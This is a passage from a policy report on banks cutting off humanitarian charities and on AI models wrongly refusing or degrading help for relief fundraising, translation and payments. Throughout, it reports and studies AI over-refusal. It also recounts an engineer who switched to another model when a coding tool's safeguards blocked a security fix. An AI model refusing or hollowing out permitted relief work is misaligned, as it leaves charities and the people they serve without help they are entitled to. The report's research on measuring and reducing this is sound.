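Before the test, specialists in sanctions law and relief work should label each version as legitimate or harmful, without seeing any model's reply. They should remove pairs in which the changed detail also changes the right answer. For example, a question about sending money to an area held by an armed group may need a different answer for Yemen than for Peru. The test also needs harmful requests as controls, such as a request to write a fundraising appeal for a group on a sanctions list, because a model that helped everyone would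 otherwise get a perfect score.

Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so testers should run each prompt more than once. Jordan ran each one ten times in the main experiment. Repeats improve the estimate for each pair but do not add new pairs, so a result from ten runs of one letter may not hold for a different letter.

Jordan's scoring would also suit this test. Two models from other companies labelled each reply as complied, partial, refused or asking for clarification, and a reply counted as compliance only if both labelled it as complied. A human labelled a sample without seeing the models' labels and, where the two models agreed, gave the same label 91% of the time. Requests for clarification need a separate category because a question about who controls a fund may be the right reply. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two judge models agreed closely about over-refusal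 but much less about harmful compliance, so human experts may be needed most to score replies to the harmful controls.

Testers should record which layer of the system caused each failure, such as a regional restriction or the model's own refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas ran their models on their own machines, so they could not encounter a company's filters or account bans. Testers should also record the date of each test. Eight of the nine models in Jordan's study had names that did not specify a particular version, so repeating the test might measure a different model.

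Suppose a test has 400 pairs of legitimate requests, each with a Yemen version and a Peru version. A version counts as refused if the model refuses it in most runs. The model refuses 36 of the Yemen versions (9%) and 8 of the Peru versions (2%). These invented results might break down as follows.

| | Peru answered | Peru refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Yemen answered** | 361 | 3 |
| **Yemen refused** | 31 | 5 |

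The country made no difference in the 361 pairs where the model answered both versions or the five where it refused both. McNemar's test, the standard method for such data, therefore uses only the 34 pairs whose outcomes differ. If the country had no effect, the refused version in each of these pairs would be as likely to be Yemen as Peru, and a split at least as lopsided as 31 to 3 would occur by chance about once in 1.3 million tests.

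The refusals could overlap less than this. If the model never refused both versions of a pair, 44 pairs would differ, split 36 to 8. Chance would produce a split that lopsided about once in 39,000 tests, so the conclusion would be the same. In the example with five overlapping refusals, the gap is 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

A result like this would show that naming Yemen made refusal more likely on these tasks. Showing that the refusals were wrong would require the experts' labels. The result would not show whether the model reacted to war, sanctions or the country's association with terrorism, though versions naming other countries could help.

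A test with 400 pairs can miss small differences. If the model refused eight Yemen versions and four Peru versions, the gap could easily be due to chance. Even a model that refused none of 400 requests could have a true refusal rate of about 0.7%.

### What a refusal costs

A count of refusals doesn't show how much harm each one did. In the earlier example, suppose that 99% of the people behind the 49,995 wrongly flagged requests get an answer after spending two minutes rewording their request. Together they lose about 1,650 hours, or 17 hours for each malicious request stopped. Most of the serious harm then falls on the other 500 people, and its extent depends on what they needed and whether they could get it elsewhere.

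One way to weight a refusal is to multiply what the user stands to lose by the chance that the refusal causes the loss. A charity that is refused help with an appeal due in a month might lose only the $200 it pays a translator instead. If the same charity has a $50,000 grant application due tonight, and the refusal raises its chance of missing the deadline by 30 percentage points, the expected loss is $15,000, or 75 times as much, even if the two requests are almost identical.

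If auditors measured losses only in dollars, refusing to help a large agency with a brochure could count as more harmful than refusing to answer a village clinic's question about a medicine label. Auditors could instead grade losses by severity, from inconvenience to danger to someone's health. Any grades will be open to dispute, so relief workers should help set them before anyone sees the results, and auditors should also publish the unweighted counts.

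A measure of harm should weight urgency heavily, especially for the 45% of nonprofits described by ACAMS Today that do humanitarian relief work. For an AI refusal, the delay to measure is the time until the user gets a usable answer from any source. That could be two minutes for a London office with several subscriptions and two days for a field office that has to find a translator.

The banking evidence also supports weighting each refusal by how many alternatives the user has. Borchert and De Haas report that exporters suffered more when their bank had few correspondent banks to begin with. An auditor could send each refused request to other models available in the user's country and see how many answer it. But an alternative can have drawbacks, such as weaker security, and the auditor should count those too.

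Hedged and degraded answers should count as partial losses. Suppose the model writes both letters, but the Yemen version leaves out the donation link and opens with a paragraph about sanctions. Graders could check each letter, with the country names hidden, against a list of what a usable appeal needs. A missing donation link may do more harm than an open refusal, because the charity might send the letter without noticing.

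An account ban blocks all of the user's later requests, so counting it as one refusal would understate the harm. The share of appeals that succeed is a poor guide to how many bans were wrong, since people who appeal may have better cases than those who don't, or may just be more persistent. Reviewing a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed, would give a better estimate.

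People who have stopped asking AI for help are the hardest to count, because they leave no new requests to count. A developer could compare the share of users who return after a first refusal with the share of similar users who return after an answer. Researchers could ask charities which tasks they have stopped giving to AI and why. They should include charities that no longer use AI.

The methods of the trade studies could also help here. When a developer loosens a classifier on a known date, researchers could compare the affected users with similar users whose requests the classifier never covered. If the affected users start returning more often or finishing more work, the old classifier was probably harming them more than one would infer from its refusal count.

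### Auditing errors by language

Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew posts provides a precedent. Meta commissioned BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, to review how it handled content during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR's *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022) concluded that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and had more often failed to remove Hebrew content that broke its rules. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

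Meta mistakenly hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results after a contractor copied terms from a US Treasury terrorist list that included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades. Al-Aqsa is also the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques. BSR found no intentional bias at Meta, but the error affected people posting about the mosque just as intentional bias would have.

BSR looked for both kinds of error in both languages, so it found harmful Hebrew posts that a review of wrongful removals alone would have missed. An audit of an AI developer should likewise report false refusals and harmful compliance separately for Arabic, English and other languages that relief workers use. Comparing overall refusal rates would not be enough, because a higher rate in one language could reflect more misuse, more mistakes or both.

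### What outsiders cannot measure

Outsiders can check which countries a service covers, run matched-pair tests and survey charities. But they can't use these methods to find out how many legitimate charity requests a developer receives or what share it refuses. The developer would have to supply those numbers, along with counts of account bans by reason, country and language, and the results of any human review.

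Raw refusal rates from a developer could still mislead. Suppose that 10% of requests mentioning Yemen are harmful, compared with 1% for Peru, and that the model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 2% of legitimate ones for both countries. It would refuse 10.8% of Yemen requests and 2.9% of Peru requests, even though it treats honest users asking about either country the same. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by calculating what each group's refusal rate would be if every group had the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts. To find the mix in real traffic, someone would first have to label a sample of both flagged and unflagged requests.

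Those requests may contain donors' names, patients' records or the location of a shelter, so an auditor might have to work inside the company under confidentiality rules and publish only totals. Even then, the company's records would end with the conversation, so somebody would have to ask the clinic in Yemen whether it got its letter translated and what harm the delay caused.

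## Which remedies changed how banks treat charities?

The clearest report of banks changing their behaviour comes from the Netherlands, where guidance from their own association led them to lower the risk ratings of many nonprofits. Humanitarian exemptions made it lawful to pay for far more aid, but banks were still blocking or delaying transfers to Afghanistan three years after the UN adopted an exemption for it. Hardly anyone counted accounts or payments before and after a remedy, so most of the evidence is testimony.

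### FATF's new standards

FATF's Recommendation 8 is meant to protect nonprofits from abuse by terrorist financiers, but some governments used it to justify heavy controls on charities in general. FATF (2023) revised it to correct this. Governments must now identify the organisations that meet FATF's definition of a nonprofit, assess the risks to them and apply measures that fit those risks. FATF expects only a small portion to face a high risk. Governments need not make charities carry out bank-style customer checks, and need not add measures where charities' own controls are adequate.

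In February 2025 FATF changed its standards more generally, replacing "commensurate" with "proportionate", which it defined as matching the level of risk and effectively reducing it (FATF, 2025). Countries must also allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower. Guidance that June was blunter about banks: "wholesale de-risking is contrary to" the risk-based approach, as quoted in *Key outcomes from the June 2025 FATF Plenary impacting civil society*.

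Simpler checks should help a Scout group more than a charity that pays for a clinic in Yemen, because a bank can reasonably decide that the second charity's account is not low-risk. That charity would still benefit if its bank judged it by its controls instead of by where it sends money, but FATF can't order a bank to do that. It sets standards for governments, which have to change their own rules and persuade examiners and banks to follow them.

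Nigeria's experience suggests that a country can meet FATF's standards with little effect on how its banks treat charities. Spencer and Alderson (2025), in *Financial access challenges specific to non-profit organisations, notably local and faith-based organisations*, summarised a closed meeting of charities, banks and governments held in December 2024. Nigeria's 2022 risk assessment treated nonprofits as a separate group for the first time, and a nonprofit representative took part. This brought Nigeria into line with FATF's standards, but banks kept treating nonprofits as high-risk and suddenly freezing their accounts.

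That assessment predates the 2023 revision, so it applies to the older standard. FATF conceded in 2023 that its earlier clarifications had brought many improvements but left serious problems. Spencer and Alderson found that many regulators still knew little about FATF's newer guidance.

### Exemptions and licences

UN Security Council Resolution 2664, adopted in December 2022, exempts humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in UN sanctions. It permits the "provision, processing or payment of funds" needed to deliver aid on time or to support basic human needs. The word "processing" covers the banks that carry a payment as well as the charity that sends it. In December 2024, Resolution 2761 extended the exemption indefinitely for the sanctions on Islamic State (ISIL) and Al-Qaida. The US Treasury's general licences provide similar exemptions from American sanctions, and anyone who meets their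 terms can use them without applying.

The resolution lifts only the UN's asset freezes. It doesn't change national criminal law, so the American material support offence still applies. A bank's lawyers therefore have to check more than the resolution before calling a payment safe.

In October 2024 ICVA, a global network of aid groups, surveyed nonprofits about the effects of Resolution 2664. Spencer and Alderson report that 80% of respondents knew of the resolution, but only 10% had noticed any change in how hard it was to transfer funds. More than half were unsure whether it had made any practical difference to their work.

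These answers make a large improvement unlikely. They can't rule out a small one, because a charity whose transfer arrives on time can't know that the bank would have stopped it without the exemption. Sixty-five percent of respondents complained about complex rules and inconsistent enforcement. A new exemption can add to that complexity, at least at first, if each country writes it into law differently.

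### Afghanistan and Syria

Afghanistan is a good test because its exemption came early. The Taliban took power in August 2021, and that December Security Council Resolution 2615 exempted humanitarian aid from the sanctions on them. *Safeguarding Humanitarian Banking Channels* (Moret, 2023) reports that banks' withdrawal after the takeover left only around four correspondent relationships into the country. At the December 2024 meeting, a representative of the Citizens Organisation for Advocacy and Resilience (COAR), an Afghan aid group, said that international transfers "continue to be significantly delayed". Correspondent banks were still blocking payments because of sanctions, despite both UN exemptions.

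COAR can receive money into its own bank account when it works with certain international charities. Otherwise it relies on money-service companies, which receive the donor's payment in an account in a third country. Some donors have withdrawn consent to this arrangement, so a charity can lose a lawful way to receive money even when no bank objects.

Sanctions may not be the only obstacle. Afghan banks also had trouble using the SWIFT messaging network, and a foreign bank might avoid Afghanistan simply because there is little business there. COAR's experience shows that an aid group could still face serious delays three years after the UN had declared such payments permissible. The exemption may still have helped, since without it the last few correspondent banks might have left.

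In Syria, active correspondent relationships fell from around 12 in 2019 to four in 2021, according to Moret. That decline came before Resolution 2664, so it is part of the problem the exemption had to address and can't be used to measure the exemption's effect. Two years after the resolution was adopted, a women-led Syrian peacebuilding group told the same meeting that it had set up in several countries but had managed to open only one bank account. Once a bank learned what the group funded, it closed the account. The group had considered founding its own bank.

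The UN exemption may not have covered all of that group's work, because peacebuilding doesn't obviously support a basic human need. The American licences do cover it, but a bank in Turkey or Germany may have little interest in reading them for one small customer.

### Why permission often failed

An exemption mainly reduces the risk of a penalty, which is one of the costs that lead banks to drop charities. In the earlier example, a small charity's account brought in $3,000 a year and cost $2,000 to check. Suppose an exemption removed the legal risk completely, but the bank had to spend another $1,200 a year confirming that each payment qualified. The bank would then lose $200 a year on the account. Simpler terms might add much less to the cost, but the bank would still earn at most $1,000 a year.

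The other banks on the route would also have to trust the exemption. In the earlier example of four banks that each independently stopped 5% of payments, about 19% of payments failed. If the charity's own bank trusted the exemption and stopped none, the other three would still stop about 14%.

These calculations are illustrative, but they fit the testimony from Afghanistan, where correspondent banks were blocking the payments. They also suggest that remedies should help more if they make checks cheaper or reassure correspondent banks directly. Moret reached a similar view in a paper based on a June 2022 workshop of 38 specialists, rating support for correspondent banks, including help with the cost of checks, as highly transferable between countries and moderately easy to adopt.

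### Protected payment routes

When ordinary banking into a country has nearly collapsed, governments can try to keep one payment channel open. For North Korea, the UN allowed a small Russian bank, Sputnik, to deal with the country's Foreign Trade Bank so that UN agencies could pay for their work. But the arrangement relied mainly on one bank, which could withdraw or have problems of its own.

Some governments have sent aid money from their foreign ministry's account to their embassy's account in the country concerned, and the embassy has passed it on to selected charities. Spencer and Alderson describe the results as limited. Moret rated such emergency routes low for ease of adoption and use elsewhere, because they need a lot of staff and money, can create security risks and have produced few successes. They also don't usually handle payments for ordinary trade, so an embassy might pay a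 clinic's nurses while the clinic's supplier still had no way to pay for imported medicine.

A government can instead give banks written assurance that it won't penalise them for handling certain aid payments. This seems more promising because it addresses the correspondent bank's fear. But an American bank would want the assurance from American authorities, and a letter from one agency wouldn't necessarily bind prosecutors or stop a private lawsuit. NatWest had assurances from British authorities about Interpal and still spent 17 years in American courts.

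A large international charity can also receive the donor's money and send it to local groups by the best means available, such as a local transfer, mobile money or cash. Spencer and Alderson list this route, which needs no special bank, among the most effective. In Myanmar, which FATF blacklisted in 2022, 14 established local organisations do this for smaller groups that could not pass a donor's checks on their own.

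Pooling makes sense for the bank as well. Suppose 20 groups like the small charity send their money through one intermediary. Its account brings in $60,000 a year, the same as their separate accounts would together, but costs $20,000 to check instead of $40,000. The bank could then accept a 1 in 25,000 risk of a $50 million loss from each group, twice what it would accept if the groups banked separately. The bank saves money only because the intermediary takes over much of the checking, so someone has to pay the intermediary for that work.

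This route makes the small groups dependent on an intermediary. They still have no foreign banking access of their own, and an intermediary that leaves the country or changes its priorities can cut them off. Spencer and Alderson warn that the arrangement can entrench the power of international charities just as donors are promising to fund local groups directly.

### Talks that led somewhere

Many countries have set up regular meetings between government, banks and charities. Moret counted more than 40 dialogues and research projects on de-risking over about ten years, and judged that the situation was still deteriorating. It might have deteriorated faster without them, but Moret's finding is a good reason to judge talks by what the participants changed afterwards.

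In Nigeria, a working group met three times in 2024, starting in April. Officials and banks acknowledged that the rules burdened nonprofits disproportionately, despite little evidence of terrorist financing. A participant from a Nigerian civil society group called the first meeting "a real eye-opener for the banks". This was a useful start, but there was no report of accounts reopening or payments speeding up. In Britain, the Foreign Office changed its sanctions requirements in response to joint research by charities and a bank. The change could reduce charities' paperwork without requiring banks to accept more risk.

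The Dutch talks changed how banks rate charities. In 2023 the Dutch Banking Association published a common standard for what banks need to know about nonprofit customers. According to Spencer and Alderson, banks then lowered the risk ratings of many nonprofit customers. A standard like this can lower the cost of checks, because a charity can prepare its documents before it applies and the bank has less to work out.

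The Dutch dealt with discrimination separately. After the national coordinator against racism spoke in April 2023 about banks' structural discrimination against Muslims, the finance ministry, the central bank and six large banks each looked into it. In May 2024 the association issued guidance on how to avoid profiling customers by religion or ethnicity. This is encouraging because it took about a year to get from a complaint to research to instructions for bank staff.

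The evidence for the Dutch result is still limited. Spencer and Alderson don't say how many nonprofits received lower risk ratings or whether those nonprofits' payments arrived sooner. The charities that banks consider riskiest may have gained least. A correspondent bank in New York also doesn't have to accept a Dutch bank's lower risk rating.

### Notice and reasons in Britain

Britain has given customers more time and information when a bank closes their account. Under *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), a bank must give at least 90 days' notice, up from two months. It must also explain the closure in enough detail for the customer to understand it, and say how to complain. DLA Piper's *Terminating payment services* (2025) notes that the rules also apply to payment and e-money companies, including online processors. Charities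 depend on these companies for donations. LaunchGood, a crowdfunding platform for Muslims, told the December 2024 meeting that financial and payment companies had closed its accounts, and that it was working to become a payment processor itself.

The new duties apply only to contracts signed on or after 28 April 2026. Charities with older contracts keep the old two months' notice and gain no right to an explanation. So far, the rules can have affected only accounts less than eight months old, and these are too few and too new to show whether the rules work.

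The exceptions could also leave some relief charities without a termination notice. A bank need not send one if it cannot complete the customer checks that money laundering law requires, or if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is using the account for a serious crime. A charity whose trustees live in a war zone and can't produce the usual identity papers might fall under the first exception.

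The notice could help other charities. If the rules had applied to the human rights group that lost its only account over a "change in risk policy", it would have had three months to pay its staff and move its £200,000. A fuller explanation might also have let it correct a mistake. But no other bank would take the group, so it might well have ended up without an account anyway. The notice rules also don't help a charity whose account stays open while its transfers are stuck, which is the more common complaint.

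Belgium gives registered nonprofits a legal right to a basic bank account. This should let a small charity pay its rent and salaries, but it can't guarantee that money will reach Syria, because foreign correspondent banks have no duty to serve a Belgian charity.

### Fair access in the United States

The US executive order of August 2025 deals with banks that turn customers away because of their beliefs or lawful business. It could help a charity that lost its account because it was Muslim or because the bank objected to its Gaza aid for political reasons. It offers much less to a charity that a bank dropped for fear of terrorist financing, even if the fear was exaggerated.

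The Comptroller's October 2026 findings have the same focus. *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) lists the industries that banks had restricted, such as oil and gas, coal, firearms, tobacco, detention centres and digital assets. The nonprofits Brown mentions include abortion-rights and gun-rights groups that Capital One declined to serve. Relief charities do not appear in either account. Their absence doesn't show that the banks treated them well, since a review of political motives could easily miss a bank that rejected a charity for working in Yemen.

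The regulator concluded that the banks "largely lacked clear and measurable standards" for judging risks to their reputation, and it has stopped considering reputation when it examines banks. This change could still help relief groups, because a bank worried about bad press over a charity's work in Gaza now has one less regulatory reason to drop the charity. The cost of checking its payments and the penalties for a terrorist link have not changed.

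Another American policy may push banks the other way. On 19 May 2026 President Trump signed an order on immigrants' use of banks. It told the Treasury to send banks a list of warning signs linked to people without permission to work. Banks may ask about a customer's immigration status when they see other signs of risk, but the order does not require them to ask every customer, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Boston 25 News reports that banks had lobbied against a compulsory check, arguing that it would be expensive and create a lot of paperwork.

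The order did not change the law immediately, but *New Presidential Order on Bank Accounts and ITINs* (2026), a guide from the consumer law organisation NCLC, warns that the order could eventually affect anyone who regularly sends money abroad. A Somali family in Minneapolis could therefore face new questions from its bank, even though the government says it wants fair access to banking.

That June, Berry reported that experts had linked the abrupt loss of more than 20,000 consumers' accounts to the administration's immigration policies. The order can't explain all of these closures, because they took place over several months and Berry's article appeared only five weeks after the order. Banks may have been responding to the general direction of policy before anyone told them to act. These consumer figures don't show how many charities or remittance companies lost accounts, but they suggest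 that political pressure can make banks more cautious even while other rules call for less caution.

### What the banks object to

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told Axios that it supported rules against political and religious discrimination as long as banks could keep managing risk soundly. It is harder to decide whether a government should make a bank keep a customer it considers too risky or too expensive.

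Banks complain that regulators can punish them whether or not they comply. Mondaq's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings From Debanking Investigation* describes them as having to obey today's requirements while facing later repercussions from the same regulators for having obeyed. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase agreed with the administration that years of scrutiny had made the industry too cautious. On this view, regulators should first stop rewarding excessive caution, and many banks would then keep more customers without being forced to.

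Cost is also a serious objection to a duty to serve. If a bank loses $200 a year on a small charity's account, a duty to keep the account makes the bank or its other customers pay for a public benefit. The bank might raise fees to recover the money, or discourage the charity with slow service and repeated questions. Public money for the checks would address this objection better than compulsion alone. Banks would still fear a $50 million penalty, so a duty to serve would also need some legal protection for banks that had done the checks properly.

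Requiring banks to explain account closures costs less, and the case for it is stronger. American banks are already allowed to give reasons, and Pratt (2026) argues in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that regulators should make them do so. The main objection is that an explanation can warn a criminal. Exempting suspicious cases doesn't fully solve this, because a customer who gets no explanation when everyone else gets a detailed one can guess why.

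That danger is smaller when the problem is a fact the charity already knows, such as the name of a supplier on a blocked payment. The bank can ask for proof of the supplier's identity without saying whether it has reported anyone.

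## How can AI developers limit wrongful refusals without helping terrorist fundraising?

AI developers already use several measures that could reduce wrongful refusals, but mostly outside charity work. The table separates these existing measures from proposals for charities.

| Measure | Already in use | Proposal for charity work |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | General bans on helping terrorism | A fundraising rule about recipients and conduct |
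| Partial help | OpenAI's safe-completion training | Checks that charities get complete answers when they should |
| Verified access | Anthropic's scheme for security professionals | Vouching by charity registers and umbrella bodies |
| Appeals | Reviews of account bans and some blocks | Appeals against any refusal, with deadlines |
| Reporting | Counts of bans and appeals | False refusal rates by region and language |
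| Testing | Developers' own tests of over-refusal | Tests written with aid organisations |

### A rule about recipients and conduct

Rules that react to particular words can block honest requests and let harmful ones through. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked o3, an older OpenAI model, for the same details of a circuit that ignites firework material in two different ways. The model gave full instructions when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". A fundraising rule that reacted to "Yemen" or "zakat" would have the same weakness, because an honest charity has to tell donors where it works, while a front for an armed group can leave the place out.

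A better rule would depend on who receives the money and what the user is trying to do. It might read as follows.

1. Help with honest fundraising for relief work, including in places where a listed terrorist group operates.
2. Do not refuse just because a request mentions a particular country, religion, language or armed group.
3. If there is real doubt about who will receive or control the money, ask.
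4. Refuse if a listed group would receive or control any of the money, unless a licence or exemption covers the payment. Refuse if the user wants to deceive donors or hide where the money is going.
5. When refusing, say which part of the request caused the refusal and what facts could change the answer.

Suppose a charity wants an appeal for a clinic in a district that a listed group controls. A group that governs a district may also run its clinics or tax them, so there is real doubt about who would benefit. The model should ask three questions:

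- Which organisation will receive the donations, and through what account or web page?
- Who runs the clinic and hires its staff?
- Does the armed group take fees, fuel or medicine from the clinic?

An AI model should ask all its questions in one message, because a charity's field office with a poor connection may struggle with a long exchange. The model should then use the answers to decide what to do.

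| Charity's answer | Model's response |
|---|---|
| The charity runs the clinic, and the group takes nothing | Write the full appeal |
| The charity runs the clinic but doesn't know whether the group takes anything | Write the appeal, and advise the charity to find out before it sends money |
| The group charges the clinic fees | Explain that paying them could be a crime, and hold the appeal until the charity has legal advice |
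| The group's own health office runs the clinic | Decline unless a licence or exemption applies, and explain why |
| The charity won't say who receives the money | Decline |

The fees case is the hardest because holding back the appeal could leave patients without a clinic, but writing it could help raise money for a listed group and expose the charity to prosecution. Unlike a model, a lawyer can look at the actual payments.

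No one has published a test of a fundraising rule like this one, but some models already question users before helping. In its safety report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model tends to raise concerns earlier than previous models, for instance by asking what a requested item is for before starting work. In tests of cybersecurity coding, it refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but it also over-refused more. Asking questions evidently doesn't prevent wrongful refusals in every kind of work.

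### Partial help

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in 2025, to judge whether its own answer would be safe, instead of deciding mainly from the user's apparent intent. This method, which OpenAI calls safe-completion training, teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on illegal activity from whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing to whether the answer would make wrongdoing materially easier. The model should still refuse if a user states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information is general.

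During training, each reply gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A severe violation has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets a low reward because it is unhelpful. Suppose a user asks how to get money to a fuel supplier without the bank learning where it is going. Instructions for disguising the payment might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. An overview of licences and lawful payment routes might score 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.7. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, so the model would learn to give the overview.

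The same formula can teach a model to give honest users less help than it should if the safety scores are wrong. Suppose a complete appeal letter for a lawful clinic scores 1 for helpfulness but only 0.6 for safety because of the armed group nearby. A page of vague advice that scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety would then score higher overall. Flat refusals might become rarer, but charities still wouldn't get their letters.

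The reported results are good. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the two versions' answers to real ChatGPT prompts about illegal activity.

| | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Answer judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |

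The other helpfulness comparisons were ties. GPT-5 also beat o3 on both measures, though the two models differ in many other ways. The safe-completion models' unsafe answers tended to be less dangerous. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These results are less encouraging for honest charities than they look. In Yuan and colleagues' automated grading of the matched models, helpfulness rose only slightly for harmless and ambiguous requests. It rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for requests the grader classed as malicious, because the model offered alternatives instead of refusing outright. An honest charity would therefore gain most if the model mistook its request for a malicious one. This can happen, since the researchers say their classifier sometimes labelled ambiguous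 requests malicious. They did not report separate results for fundraising.

Partial help suits some charity tasks much better than others. It works well for questions about payments, because a model can describe lawful ways to send money without explaining how to disguise where it goes. A model can also supply a template contract for a fuel supplier, or explain how to check the supplier's name against a sanctions list without vouching for the supplier.

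Partial help works badly for translation, since a medicine label or security warning with a sentence missing can be worse than no translation. In an appeal letter, leaving out the donation link would inconvenience an honest charity but barely hinder a terrorist group, which could add its own link in seconds. The model should write the whole letter if the recipient is lawful, and none of it if the recipient is a listed group without a licence.

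*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method for making refusals more useful. It keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the reply towards an explanation and constructive alternatives. This would help a charity understand a wrongful refusal and perhaps find another way to do the task, but it would not prevent the refusal.

### Training on requests that only look harmful

Developers can also try to prevent mistaken refusals. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied why models refuse harmless requests even when their training data contains the right answers. In an older Llama model, harmful requests and harmless lookalikes could be told apart partway through processing but overlapped more and more in later stages. They also found that training on harmful requests pushed the model in a few consistent directions, which could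 make it more likely to refuse the lookalikes too.

Their method, GOAL, changes what the model learns from each harmless lookalike. If *g* is the change to the model that the lookalike would normally produce, and *Pg* is the part of that change lying along the refusal directions, GOAL uses

*g* − *Pg*

GOAL trains the model to answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones through changes unrelated to refusal, while its training on harmful requests stays the same. It also trains the model to keep the two kinds of request further apart internally. At best, GOAL did 14.03% better than the next-best method at reducing over-refusal and 1.20% better on safety.

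These are best-case gains over rival methods, so they don't show how many more honest requests a leading model would answer. But the approach needs examples of harmless requests that look harmful, and relief groups could supply plenty. The main cost would be expert labelling. If the experts wrongly labelled an appeal for a front organisation as harmless, the model would learn to help similar fronts.

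### Verified access

A developer can also relax its safeguards for users whose identity and work it has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) does this for security professionals, whose legitimate work can look like hacking. Nonprofits may apply, but the program changes only cybersecurity safeguards, so it wouldn't help a charity whose appeal letter was blocked. It is still a working example of what verification requires.

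The lowest tier requires a paid plan, a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that it has certain security controls. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and a rejected applicant can try again after seven days. Members must generally let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion. Approved members may still have some permitted requests refused.

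./techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) explains why its author, an engineer, rejected these terms. The author had asked Anthropic's coding tool to look for security problems in their own product. The tool found one with a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. The author objected to waiting days for a decision, handing over a passport or ID card, losing any exemption from data retention and perhaps being turned down anyway. They instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the European Union, which confirmed the problem and helped fix it.

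This is displacement, and it happened even though the author had a lawful purpose and probably could have met the requirements. The author doesn't mention applying, so the post is evidence of what puts people off, not of how well the scheme treats applicants. The complaint about data is only partly right, because organisations that already have a retention exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. Other organisations don't have that option.

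Small relief groups would have much more trouble than a software engineer. Volunteers first organised Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms through WhatsApp groups, and a local kitchen run this way may have no registration number. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires an original, unexpired document and rejects photocopies, digital IDs and temporary paper IDs. Someone who fled without a passport, or whose passport expired during the war, might not qualify. An individual can apply to the cybersecurity scheme without a registration number, but the approval then covers only that person, and volunteers interviewed by Ali and colleagues described accounts that several people shared.

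Verification could also put volunteers in danger. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed used to hide his phone at a hospital, and was relieved that the people who arrested him didn't find it. A record linking his face and passport to relief work could be another risk. Anthropic says a contractor, Persona, holds the ID images, that it doesn't train models on them, and that it shares them with others only where the law requires. That is reasonable protection for most customers, but a volunteer may fear the government that makes the legal demand.

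Compulsory data retention creates a similar problem. Half of the study's survey respondents worried about exposing sensitive information about the people they help. One volunteer who works with women using support services would not upload a list of the women even to have it typed up. Ali and colleagues recommend that developers let relief workers choose to have no data retained where feasible, which is close to the opposite of what Anthropic requires from security professionals.

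### Who could vouch for a small charity?

Charity registers could help developers verify applicants. Anthropic already tells security applicants that links to public registries speed up its review. A British charity could link to its entry in the Charity Commission's register, and the developer could send a code to the contact address listed there. This would help show that the applicant represents the charity, which a copied registration number can't do. The check would cost little, but it wouldn't help unregistered groups, and a registered charity can still break the law. The Holy Land Foundation was a real charity in Texas when it supported Hamas.

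An umbrella body could vouch for groups that no register covers. It might know who runs a kitchen in Khartoum, and could vouch for them without giving the developer every volunteer's passport. It could also use the model on behalf of small groups. Anthropic's cybersecurity scheme similarly lets an approved firm's staff use Claude for a customer and hand over finished work they have reviewed. A relief network could translate and check appeals in this way.

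Both arrangements have drawbacks. Someone has to pay for the umbrella body's staff, and groups outside the network could lose out because of politics or personal disputes. One careless or corrupt umbrella body could also vouch for many terrorist fronts. The developer could limit this danger by checking a random sample of members and suspending the body's right to vouch if it finds serious problems. No developer has published a trial of such an arrangement for relief groups.

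Verification should only expand what a charity can do. If developers required it for ordinary appeals and translations, groups without the necessary documents would lose help they have now, and a measure meant to reduce over-refusal would have an effect much like de-risking. Anthropic's cybersecurity scheme avoids this problem because everyday secure programming doesn't require approval.

### Reasons and appeals

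A useful explanation would show the charity whether a classifier, the model or an account restriction stopped the request, what the problem was, and how to correct a mistake. For example, the model might respond that it couldn't determine who controls the clinic's bank account, but could continue if the charity explained this.

Many current refusals fall short of that. In Li and colleagues' study of harmful prompts, 23% of refusals gave no reason, 6% cited the developer's rules, and 70% gave an ethical or legal reason, which usually put the blame on the request. Moral criticism may be appropriate when a request is harmful, but it would in effect accuse a wrongly refused charity of supporting terrorism. More usefully, 39% of the refusals went on to provide a safer alternative.

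Li and colleagues also cite two earlier studies of how users react to refusals. In Wester and colleagues' study, people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or suggested an alternative. Zheng and colleagues found that people viewed unexplained refusals more negatively than safe general answers. This is decent evidence that explanations improve the experience of being refused, but it doesn't show that they help people get the task done.

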